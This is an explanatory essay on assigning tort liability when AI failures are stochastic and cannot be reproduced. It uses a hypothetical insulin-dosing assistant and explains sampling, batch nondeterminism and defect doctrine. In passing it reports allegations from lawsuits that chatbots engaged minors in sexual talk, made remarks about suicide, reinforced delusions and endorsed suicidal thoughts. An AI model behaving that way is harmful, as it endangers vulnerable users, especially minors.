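# Assigning liability when AI failures are stochastic and cannot be reproduced

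## What an injured person must prove after an AI failure

Liability law determines who pays when one party's conduct or product harms another. Most claims for injuries from AI systems fall under tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts. Tort law developed around accidents that leave something to examine, such as a cracked bottle or a worn brake. An AI failure may leave much less. Many AI systems can answer the same request differently on different occasions. A harmful output that such a system produces only with some probability is a stochastic failure. If investigators cannot make it happen again with the information and effort available to them, it is also an irreproducible failure, and the injured person cannot demonstrate it, which would have been the plainest evidence.

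A hypothetical hospital uses an AI dosing assistant to turn doctors' instructions into written medication orders. A doctor orders 4 units of insulin, but the assistant writes 40, and the patient receives the larger dose and is injured. Investigators then run the same order through the same assistant 1,000 times, and it writes 4 every time. The patient can sue the company that makes the assistant (the developer), the hospital that uses it (the deployer), or both.

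### The elements of a claim

To win, the patient must prove damage, either a defect in the product or carelessness by a defendant, and causation, which usually means that the injury would not have happened without that defect or carelessness. Damage is rarely hard to prove here, because the medical records show it.

Whether the patient must prove carelessness or a defect depends on the kind of claim. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the patient would have to show that the developer or the hospital owed a duty of care and fell short of it, for instance by skipping tests that a competent firm would have run. Under strict liability, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective but not that its maker was careless, and the developer could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful.

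In American and British civil courts, the standard of proof is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above one half. Courts in some continental European countries, including Germany, require more, and the judge must be convinced. The "more likely than not" standard is lower than the criminal one, but a claimant who has the best available explanation can still lose. Suppose the evidence leaves a 45 per cent chance that the assistant produced the 40 by itself, a 30 per cent chance that another hospital program altered the number, and a 25 per cent chance that a member of staff mistyped it. The claim against the assistant's developer fails because 45 per cent is below one half, even though the assistant is the most likely source of the error.

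Strict liability exists largely because carelessness inside a factory is hard for outsiders to prove. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces the doctrine to mid-twentieth-century mass production and gives the courts' reasons for it: manufacturers were better placed to test products and track mishaps, they could spread the cost of accidents through insurance or prices, and injured people had no good way to find evidence of what had gone wrong on the assembly line. The last reason fits the insulin patient rather well. As Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* explains, a strict liability claimant need not identify where in the design or manufacturing process a defect arose. But the claimant must still persuade the court that there was a defect.

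### Three kinds of defect

American law sorts defects into three types.

- A manufacturing defect is a departure of one unit from the product's intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass.
- A design defect is a danger shared by every unit that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. A space heater that keeps running after it tips over, for want of a cheap cut-off switch, has one.
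- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that is not obvious, such as a drain cleaner with no notice that it gives off poisonous gas when mixed with bleach.

How a defect is classified matters because the tests differ. With the bottle, liability is fully strict, so the crack is enough, however good the factory's inspections were. For design claims, most American courts apply some form of risk-utility test, in which the jury weighs the design's benefits against its dangers. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential but non-binding summary of American law, the claimant must also identify a reasonable alternative design, though Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement. Warning claims depend on whether the maker acted reasonably. A design or warning claim may therefore be called strict liability but still depend on what a sensible manufacturer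 would have done.

Some tests are easier for the claimant to meet. California also lets a design claim succeed if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains. Product liability statutes in the European Union and the United Kingdom likewise use a general standard, the safety that people are entitled to expect, instead of the three American categories. A tenfold insulin error falls well short of either standard, so the patient's difficulty is in showing that the error came from the product.

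Courts sometimes help with gaps of this kind by using an inference or a presumption. An inference is a conclusion the court may draw, while a presumption is stronger because the court must draw the conclusion unless the other side rebuts it. If the patient proves only that the doctor ordered 4 and the chart says 40, and the developer offers no evidence, an inference of defect allows the jury to find for either side on that point, whereas a presumption of defect means the patient wins it.

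### Whether software is a product

All of the strict liability rules apply only to products. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption, and includes other things, such as electricity, when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible personal property. Services are not products. Sharkey explains that courts did not want to impose strict liability on doctors, accountants and architects, who sell their judgment, and so left their clients to sue in negligence. Courts have also generally refused to treat ideas, words and information as products, even when the book or disc that carries them is a product.

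Software does not fit neatly into existing legal categories. A company can distribute an AI system to millions of people, as it would a toaster, but the system produces text, as a book does, and may do work that a professional used to do. New EU legislation settles the question by defining software as a product, while US courts are still deciding.

The most important American ruling on a chatbot so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after spending months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and others. She sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. They asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service. At that stage a court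 assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid claim, so the court made no finding on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

Garcia objected to the app's content, namely sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. She also objected to its design, because the app did not confirm users' ages, had no proper means of reporting problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered users no way to exclude indecent material. The court drew on an earlier Florida case about a crash allegedly caused by a driver distracted by the Lyft app. The trial judge in that case had treated the app as a product because the complaint was about the app itself, not ideas expressed in it. The Florida district court applied the same reasoning and held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects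 in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

This limits what can count as a product defect, but the court still allowed some claims that involved content. It reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, and it declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the judge dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The negligence claim, which does not require a product, survived because by releasing the app the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The court also let Garcia proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters for any AI product built on another company's model.

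Lawyers disagree about how to read the order. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), writing on Law.com, treat it as part of a shift in mindset from service to product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question remained open. The text of the order favours the first reading, with the limit just described, but it is one trial court's view of one set of allegations. A higher court is now unlikely to review it because, as Mondaq reports, the case settled before the court reached the merits. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) dates the first news of likely settlements to January 2026.

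The AI cases that followed have mostly produced procedural orders. In February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge granted a petition to coordinate suits against OpenAI, twelve of them according to the National Law Review. The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Six months later, the court approved the claimants' team of lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. In April 2026, a federal judge in California let another strict liability and negligence suit against OpenAI go ahead, but the dispute was over whether to wait for a similar state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

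OpenAI has told a Florida federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Google's argument in a California suit is more relevant to stochastic failures. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises it as a claim that the dynamic outputs of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability. If courts accepted this argument, strict liability would not cover stochastic failures, which are already hard to prove because the outputs vary.

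Social media litigation has produced more rulings on what counts as a product, and they conflict. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about addictive platform features, the judge rejected the product claims because a platform is not tangible. The claimants went to trial on negligence instead and won a verdict against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. In the parallel federal litigation, the court declined to treat whole platforms as products but accepted that specific design features could be. A third court, in *Neville v. Snap*, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and refused to dismiss the product claims at the outset. SCOCAblog, which collects these cases, argues that courts should look at what the company built and distributed. It counts an AI medical app as a product because the app replaces human discretion with an engineered, mass-distributed system.

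Legislatures could change what an injured person must prove. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would classify chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care. The bill was still in committee in November (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*).

Much depends on how the insulin patient's lawyers frame the complaint. Alleging that the assistant wrote "40" sounds like a complaint about information. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, the patient has a much better chance of bringing a product claim by challenging the app's design, on the ground that the developer sold a dosing tool with no ceiling on the dose. If that fails, the patient can still claim negligence, as the *K.G.M.* claimants could. But those claimants could point to features that every user could see, while the insulin patient would have to show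 that carelessness caused an error nobody can reproduce.

### What the reruns take away

With a faulty infusion pump, an expert for the patient would obtain the pump, run it and record it misbehaving. Most of the technical case would follow from that recording. After 1,000 correct reruns, the same route no longer leads to proof of any of the following:

- That the assistant makes this error at all. Every test in front of the court comes out right, and the developer has 1,000 more to show. (They prove less than they seem to: a system that fails once in 10,000 runs would get through 1,000 without a failure about nine times in ten.)
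- What set the error off. Engineers find a cause by changing one condition at a time until the fault disappears, and here there is no fault to make disappear.
- That a different model or a different set of instructions would have prevented it. The original and the supposedly safer version both write 4.
- Where the error entered. Repeated failures would let an expert separate the assistant from the hospital's other software and from the staff who handled the order.
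- That reasonable testing before release would have caught it. If 1,000 runs of the very order that went wrong turn up nothing, the developer will say that no sensible test programme would have done better.

Some evidence remains even when the failure cannot be reproduced, including the 40 recorded in the chart. A claim about warnings depends mainly on what the developer knew and told the hospital, which the patient can prove from documents. A missing safeguard is also easier to test than a missing improvement to the model, because an expert can feed 40 to a dose limiter and watch it block the order without getting the assistant to write 40 again. That test would show that a safer design was available, but not that the assistant, rather than a person or another program, entered the 40 in the chart.

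### Opacity, unpredictability and irreproducibility

Discussions of AI liability often run together three different difficulties, and a claimant can face any one of them without the others.

Opacity means that no one can explain the output. According to a May 2026 commentary in the National Law Review, people often don't understand why a generative system made a given choice precisely enough for traditional defect analysis. That is a real obstacle to a design claim, but an opaque system's failure can still be reproducible. If an AI system that reads scans misses the same tumour every time it is given the same image, the patient can demonstrate the failure to the court repeatedly without anyone knowing what happened inside the model.

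An AI failure is unpredictable when no one foresaw the output. Brookings gives the example of a system for reading MRI scans that learns from thousands of images and becomes better at spotting some abnormalities but significantly worse at others. Its maker may not have foreseen this. Once someone notices the decline, though, engineers with a copy of the altered system can measure it at any time. Unpredictability mostly weakens negligence claims, because the claimant has to show that the risk was foreseeable. Brookings argues that companies should still be held responsible for such changes, since they advertise and price the system's ability to learn as a benefit.

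An output can be impossible to reproduce even when the developer understands the system and expects its errors. The developer of the dosing assistant might know, and even publish, that the software picks among possible outputs partly at random and will get about one order in a million badly wrong. That admission would help the patient argue that the risk was foreseeable. It would not show whether the software produced this particular 40 or somebody mistyped it, and rerunning the order would not settle that either.

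## Why an AI system can fail once and not again

The hospital's dosing assistant runs on a large language model, a program that writes text in small pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. If the assistant wrote 40 once and writes 4 on every rerun, something differed between the runs. The difference may have been a random number that the software drew by design, the amount of other traffic on the server, an update to the model, or a line in the patient's chart that a nurse has since corrected. Engineers can recreate most of these conditions, but only if somebody recorded them.

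### How a language model picks each token

Before writing a token, the model takes in all the text so far: its instructions, the doctor's order and whatever it has already written. It then computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the software converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one:

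probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high scores. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and starts again. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer service system with four possible next steps, which the model scores at 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
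|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row, yet the chance of a denial rises from about one in a thousand to one in 13.

Temperature has an even larger effect on rare errors. Suppose the dosing assistant has written "4" and the next token will be either "units" or "0". If the chance of "0" is one in 10,000 at a temperature of 1, it is about one in 100 at a temperature of 2 and about one in 100 million at 0.5.

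To pick a token, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. Each token covers a part of that range equal in length to its probability. If the model has written "4" and "units" covers everything up to 0.9999, a draw of 0.5 picks "units" and gives 4 units, while a draw of 0.99995 picks "0" and gives 40.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a calculation that turns a starting value, the seed, into a long series of numbers that only look random. The same seed always gives the same series. If their arithmetic also matches, which it may not, two copies of a model with the same input, settings and seed will pick the same first token, which gives them the same input for the second token, and so on to the end. If the hospital's system saved its seed, an engineer could make it draw 0.99995 again. Without the seed, investigators would be drawing new numbers and would need 10,000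 attempts on average to see another 40.

Developers can also exclude unlikely tokens. A common setting, top-p, keeps only as many of the most likely tokens as are needed to reach a chosen total probability, such as 95 per cent. In the insulin example, "units" alone exceeds 95 per cent, so a random draw under this setting could never produce the extra zero. A sampling error of this kind therefore results partly from settings that somebody chose.

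The hospital may not be the one that sets the temperature. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, returns an error if a customer sets a temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. In August 2026 it also removed the temperature setting from the standard request functions of its Python library, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

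At temperature zero, the software skips the random draw and always takes the most probable token. Most servers can still return different text for the same request, because computers round numbers during the calculation.

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every step, so the result of a long addition can depend on the order of the terms. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 and loses the other two 4s in the same way, so its answer is 1,000. Working in pairs, it gets 1,000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. The true sum is 1,012. Many language models run at about this precision, in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16 that keeps between two and three significant digits.

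The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process requests in batches because a single request would leave part of the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic, idle. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers. When a request is alone, the software splits its sum into two pairs so that two parts of the chip can work at once. With four requests, all parts of the chip are already busy, so the software adds each request's numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one. Users cannot see this happening, and other people's requests join and leave the batch between tokens.

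A language model server produces exactly the same outputs when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but that set varies. Many engineers used to attribute the differing outputs instead to the chip's many cores finishing, and so adding their results, in an unpredictable order. Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) showed that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results every time.

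Identical runs on the same hardware do sometimes differ. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026), back-to-back runs on one type of Nvidia hardware matched exactly at only 30 per cent of positions. The match rose to 100 per cent when the researchers disabled a single routine in Nvidia's software. But an expert witness who blamed a failure on inherently random hardware would usually be mistaken. The operator could have recorded the batch of requests processed together, without keeping other patients' data. Gond, Kamath and colleagues point out in *LLM-42* (2026) that the rounding in most of these routines depends on the size of the batch and not on the content of the other requests.

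Thinking Machines Lab also asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard kernels, the low-level routines that run on the chip, with batch-invariant ones, which add a request's numbers in the same order no matter how many other requests are processed with it, all 1,000 responses were identical.

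Rounding can change a token only where two candidates are nearly tied. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) repeated the same prompts 50 times on several models and four types of chip. About 90 per cent of the probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01 per cent. The variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and very small for those near 0 or 1.

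If the model gave "0" a one in 10,000 chance in the insulin order, rounding would almost never lift it above "units" at temperature zero. A 40 caused by rounding would therefore mean that the model rated the two almost equally likely for this order, and a court should treat that as a worse fault in the model than an unlucky draw. The 1,000 correct reruns would be weak evidence against rounding if the investigators ran them one at a time on an idle test machine, because they would have repeated the same calculation each time.

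Long outputs offer more chances for a near-tie, and one changed token alters everything after it. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models at temperature zero on 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a competition mathematics test, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. When the researchers switched to 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the variation on AIME'24 disappeared and the variation on the larger tests fell below 0.4 points.

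More recent measurements gave similar results. In November 2026, Xin, Feng and colleagues reported in *Detent* that changing only the server load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5 per cent. Gond and colleagues compared answers that a model gave alone with answers it gave under load. The texts typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but had almost nothing in common after the first mismatch. A medication order is only a line or two long, so rounding has few opportunities to change it, but a single changed digit can make the order wrong.

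### What repeatable output costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they do not use the fastest arrangement for each batch size. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with standard software. Its first deterministic version (one that always gives the same output for the same input) took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42.

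Later estimates of how much repeatable output slows a system vary widely. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74 per cent. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a single request that needed repeatable output slowed all 11 requests in its batch by more than half. Xin and colleagues got repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8 per cent extra delay, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its V4 model with "minimal performance overhead". These tests used different models, chips and workloads, so they cannot be used to rank the methods, but they show that a developer can no longer assume that repeatable output will double its costs.

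Operators can make some requests repeatable without doing so for all of them. The system that Gond and colleagues built writes text at full speed, rechecks it in batches of a fixed size, and goes back to the last matching token if it finds a difference. It rechecks only the requests that an operator selects. A hospital could pay for repeatability on medication orders and leave it off for appointment letters, so cost is a weaker excuse for not having it on outputs that can injure someone.

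Operators can already get such modes in vLLM and SGLang, the two main open-source programs for running language models on servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks of the Thinking Machines post, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts its overhead at about 34 per cent. The *Batch Invariance* documentation describes vLLM's mode as a beta feature that operators have to switch on. Its examples use a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, so operators can get repeatable output without giving up sampling.

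Commercial providers offer less reproducibility. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has let customers set a seed but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

Switching on a deterministic mode does not guarantee that a failure can be reproduced either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether the modes in vLLM and SGLang gave identical raw scores when they varied the batch, the way the software divided up the prompt, and its reuse of earlier work. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations matched every time. On Gemma3-4B, all four produced mismatches in every category. That model is not on vLLM's list of tested models, and a tiny difference in scores need not change any text, so the result doesn't show that the modes fail at their intended job. But it does mean that a developer who tells a court it used deterministic mode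 should have to show that the mode worked for that model on that hardware. The mode also has to be on when the failure happens. If the developer switches it on afterwards, the assistant will give one stable answer, which may not be the answer it gave the patient.

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism should not be the default. They object on safety grounds that a tester who runs each prompt once in a deterministic mode sees a single answer and misses the rare dangerous ones that repeated sampling would reveal. This is a good reason to test with many different seeds, but it does little to justify running a hospital system that cannot repeat its own outputs, because a system that records its seeds can vary from one request to the next and still reproduce any output. Determinism does not make an answer correct, but if a deterministic assistant wrote 40 for this order, it would do so every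 time, and the patient could demonstrate the error in court.

### Changed models, changed inputs and faulty chips

Controlling seeds and rounding won't reproduce a failure if the investigators are testing a different model. Joshi and colleagues note that cloud providers may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling customers. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to its responses to help customers track such changes. A hospital that saved the fingerprint could show that something had changed, but it could not use the fingerprint to restore the old system.

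Providers also withdraw old models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a year after the date in its version name, and ordinary requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply for continued access. Lawsuits over medical injuries often begin more than a year after the injury, when the only working copy of the model may belong to the company the patient is suing. A hospital that used an open model could have kept its own copy.

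The input may also have changed. Besides the doctor's order, the assistant may read the patient's chart, dosing guidelines and earlier messages, which the software around the model adds. Suppose that at 9:00 the chart still listed a 40-unit dose from a previous admission, the assistant copied it, and a nurse deleted the line at 9:20. Every rerun after 9:20 would give the right dose. The failure would look random only because nobody saved the 9:00 text. An engineer who could feed that text back into the model might get 40 units every time.

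Agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as searching the web or querying a database, have more sources of variation between runs. A web page may change, or a database may time out and send the system to a backup source. Small differences also grow from step to step. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects either "active" customers or both "active" and "pending" ones. The two queries differ by a few tokens but return different records, which every later step builds on. Engineers usually cannot restore the outside world to its earlier state, but they can save each response when it arrives and feed it back during a replay.

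Hardware faults are the cause closest to pure chance. A stray particle or a marginal component can flip one of the bits, or binary digits, that make up a stored number. Rounding changes a number's last digits, but a flipped bit can multiply it by billions, which is enough to make the system write "0" even when "units" was much more likely. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flips in stored data, but it does not check the arithmetic. If a passing disturbance caused the error, rerunning the system will not reproduce it. If the chip is permanently defective, the error may recur on that chip but never on the investigators' machine. A hardware fault is an unlikely explanation for any one wrong dose, but a defendant can always suggest it, and nobody can rule it out without the machine's error reports.

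### Which failures could be replayed

Of the failures in the table below, only those caused by a passing hardware fault can never be replayed. The others become irreproducible because someone used a faster server mode, discarded an old model or did not save an input. Those decisions may have been sensible, since storage costs money and medical inputs are private. But when a developer tells the court that nobody can reproduce the failure, its own choices about cost and recording may be the reason. Every replay needs the same model, the same settings and the complete input, so the last column lists only the requirements specific to each cause.

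| Cause | Random in principle, or under-recorded? | What would allow replay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling above temperature zero | Random by design, but repeatable once the seed is known | The seed, and arithmetic that matches the original run |
| Server load and batch size | Under-recorded | The batch sizes during the original run, or a batch-invariant mode that was already on |
| Different chips or software versions | Under-recorded | The type and number of chips, and the exact software versions |
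| Model update or retirement | Under-recorded | The exact version, and a preserved copy of it |
| Missing context | Under-recorded | The full text that the model received, including chart entries and hidden instructions |
| Changed web pages, databases or tool results | Under-recorded, though the outside world will not repeat itself | A saved copy of every response |
| Timeouts and retries | Often a matter of chance timing, but recordable | A timed record of each step and the software's response to it |
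| Permanently defective chip | Under-recorded | The identity of the machine, and access to it |
| Passing hardware fault | Random in principle | Nothing, though error reports or saved intermediate results may reveal the fault |

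## Manufacturing defect or design defect

In a strict liability claim under American law, the insulin patient's lawyers have to decide whether to call the stray "40" a manufacturing defect or a design defect. The developer's care is irrelevant to a manufacturing defect but usually matters for a design defect. Courts drew this distinction for factory goods, where a cracked bottle is easy to tell from a badly shaped one. It is harder to apply to a system that writes "4" thousands of times and then writes "40".

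### What the patient must prove under each test

Open Casebook's *Products Liability* sets out both definitions from section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A product has a manufacturing defect under section 2(a) when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. It has a design defect under section 2(b) when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and the lack of that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". Either defect must already exist when the seller sells or distributes the product.

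The test for a manufacturing defect is much easier to meet than the test for a design defect. FindLaw's *U.S. Product Liability Law Undergoes Revisions* explains that a claimant under section 2(a) need not show that the product's departure from its intended design made it unreasonably dangerous. Under section 2(b), a claimant must do more than criticise the existing design and has to prove that a feasible alternative would have prevented the accident. This requirement is controversial, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, partly because the law could have let claimants offer an alternative design as evidence instead of requiring one.

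States differ, and some use wording that suits an AI claim better than the Restatement's. In a case about a house fire, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the Restatement's sections, though it drew on some of their principles (opinion on the Pennsylvania Courts website). Under California's jury instruction, *CACI No. 1202. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), a product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's design or specifications, or from "other typical units of the same product line". New Jersey Courts' model jury charge also lets a claimant prove the defect by showing that the product fell short of the maker's own "performance standards".

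### The copy, the model version or the output

A court must identify the product before it can decide whether that product departed from its intended design. The product is obvious in the case of a bottle, but there are three candidates in the case of an AI system, and the same 40 is classified differently under each.

| Unit | What a court would compare it with | How the rare 40 would count |
|---|---|---|
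| The installed copy | The developer's master copy and specified settings | A manufacturing defect only if this copy or its settings differ |
| The model version | Other designs that the developer could have used | A design defect if a reasonable alternative would have made fewer such errors |
| The single output | The dose the doctor ordered, or the assistant's other outputs | A manufacturing defect, however careful the developer was |

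Software copies are nearly always identical. An engineer can confirm this by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for the hospital's copy and for the developer's original. If the two match, the copy has not departed from anything. Occasionally one will. A download may be corrupt, or the developer's technician may install the assistant at a temperature of 2 when the specification calls for 0.5. For the insulin order, that mistake would make the extra zero about a million times more likely. This installation would have a manufacturing defect in the ordinary sense, and the patient could prove it from the settings file without ever seeing a second 40. (If the hospital changed the setting itself after delivery, the product was not defective when the developer sold it.)

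Usually, though, the copy will be sound and the settings correct, and the error will come from the model. Every copy of one model version contains the same weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Given the same input and settings, every copy therefore has essentially the same chance of writing 40, and that chance is a feature of the design. Ramakrishnan similarly writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that model malfunctions "probably cannot be characterized" as manufacturing defects, because lawyers generally understand these as flaws in the construction of a particular product, not in a whole product line.

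The best argument for treating the output as the unit is that the output injured the patient. One 40 among thousands of correct orders looks a lot like one cracked bottle from a sound bottling line. California's Supreme Court gave this argument some support in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which the Judicial Council quotes. The court described a defective product as one that differs from the manufacturer's "intended result" or from other "ostensibly identical units". The developer of a dosing assistant plainly intends the written dose to match the ordered one, so the 40 can be compared with a definite intended result. A general chatbot asked for advice about a divorce has no single intended answer, so the comparison would be much harder.

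Whether the New Jersey wording also helps depends on how the developer drafted its standard. A single 40 fails the standard if the developer's documents require the written dose to match the ordered dose, but one wrong order in 2,000 meets it if the developer promised 99.95 per cent accuracy.

A developer could answer that it sold the hospital a system, and that the 40 did not exist at the time of sale. That answer is weaker if the developer runs the assistant on its own servers and charges for each order, because each order then looks like a separate sale. The developer could also cite *Garcia*, which is a more serious obstacle for the patient, because claiming that the text "40" is the defective product is very close to claiming that the product is information.

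The developer could also argue that the 40 did not depart from the design, because the system gave "0" a one in 10,000 chance and then drew it, as its design provides. But being able to predict how often a product will fail does not make the failures part of its design. A bottler knows that a small share of its bottles will crack, and a cracked bottle still departs from the design. The model differs because the bottler has a drawing of a bottle without a crack, whereas the only full description of the model is the set of weights that produced the 40.

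On balance, the model version is the better unit for judging defects when the error comes from the model itself. The developer sells the system, and correcting such an error changes the system for everyone. The theory that treats each output as the unit is still worth pleading as an alternative in states whose law is worded like California's or New Jersey's, at least where the task has one right answer.

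A faulty circuit in one machine's chip is a manufacturing defect whichever unit the court chooses for the assistant, because the chip departs from its own intended design. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likewise gives a faulty sensor as an example of an ordinary manufacturing defect. If the hospital bought its server separately, however, the patient may have to sue someone other than the assistant's developer, who did not supply the chip. If a stray particle flips a bit in a fault-free chip, the chip is still as its maker intended, so the patient would have to argue that the design should have included a check for such errors.

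### When the training data is wrong

Herbosch suggests that some model errors could fall under the manufacturing test if the AI product is defined narrowly. On a broad definition, the product includes the algorithm, the underlying model and the training process, so a mistake in the training data is a design mistake. On the narrow definition, the product is only the set of parameters and operations that turn an input into an output. Training data is then like a material used in a factory, so bad data could count as a manufacturing defect, as bad steel would.

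He suggests that which definition fits may depend on the case, for instance on whether the developer or the deployer did most of the training. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data in this way, but proposes it for economic reasons. Courts typically treat erroneous outputs as design problems and apply a reasonableness test, which often leaves the victim or the deployer to bear the cost. If courts classified poor training data, or inadequate training more generally, as a manufacturing defect, developers would in many cases be strictly liable.

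Suppose the developer trained the dosing assistant on scanned orders, and some doctors wrote "U" for units. A handwritten "4U" can look like "40". The developer instructed the contractor who labelled the scans to record the dose the doctor meant, but the contractor typed "40" for several hundred orders that read "4U". The data departs from the developer's own specification, and the model has learned to sometimes make the same mistake.

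This flaw may still be a manufacturing defect even though every copy of the model inherits it, although Ramakrishnan's account would seem to rule that out. If a supplier sends a car maker weak steel for a year, every car built that year departs from its blueprint, and the fault is still one of manufacture. California's instruction also fits this case, because a departure from the maker's specifications is enough even if there is no sound unit for comparison.

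Ramakrishnan makes a stronger point elsewhere, when he describes the main stage of training as an automated process of trial and error in which the weights are "discovered rather than designed". Nobody specified the weights in advance, so nobody can say which of them is wrong. An expert can, however, check the labels for errors by comparing them with the scans and the labelling instructions.

Herbosch's proposal therefore works best for identifiable mistakes in the data and less well for "inadequate training". To decide that a developer trained its model too little, a court must decide how much training would have been enough, which is the same reasonableness question he wants to avoid. Even mislabelled data raises a problem of degree. Large datasets nearly always contain some errors, and if any error made the product defective, hardly any model would be free of defects.

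The proposal also doesn't cover many stochastic failures. A model trained on perfectly labelled orders may still have a one in 10,000 chance of adding the extra zero. And even if the patient's expert finds several hundred bad labels, the patient still has to show that they led to this particular output of 40.

### Geistfeld's "perfection tax"

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, has the opposite worry, that the manufacturing test could cover too much. His views carry some weight because he is the reporter for a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements. The ALI Adviser summarises his July 2026 article, *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*.

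Geistfeld starts from the Restatement's idea that a product malfunctions when it departs from what its manufacturer manifestly intended. An airbag's maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur, so an airbag that meets those specifications has not malfunctioned even if a passenger is injured. He argues that AI safety measures are different because developers typically write them as outcomes to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every harm that the measure was supposed to prevent then departs from what the developer intended, and the developer is strictly liable for it no matter how good the measure was, a result Geistfeld calls a perfection tax.

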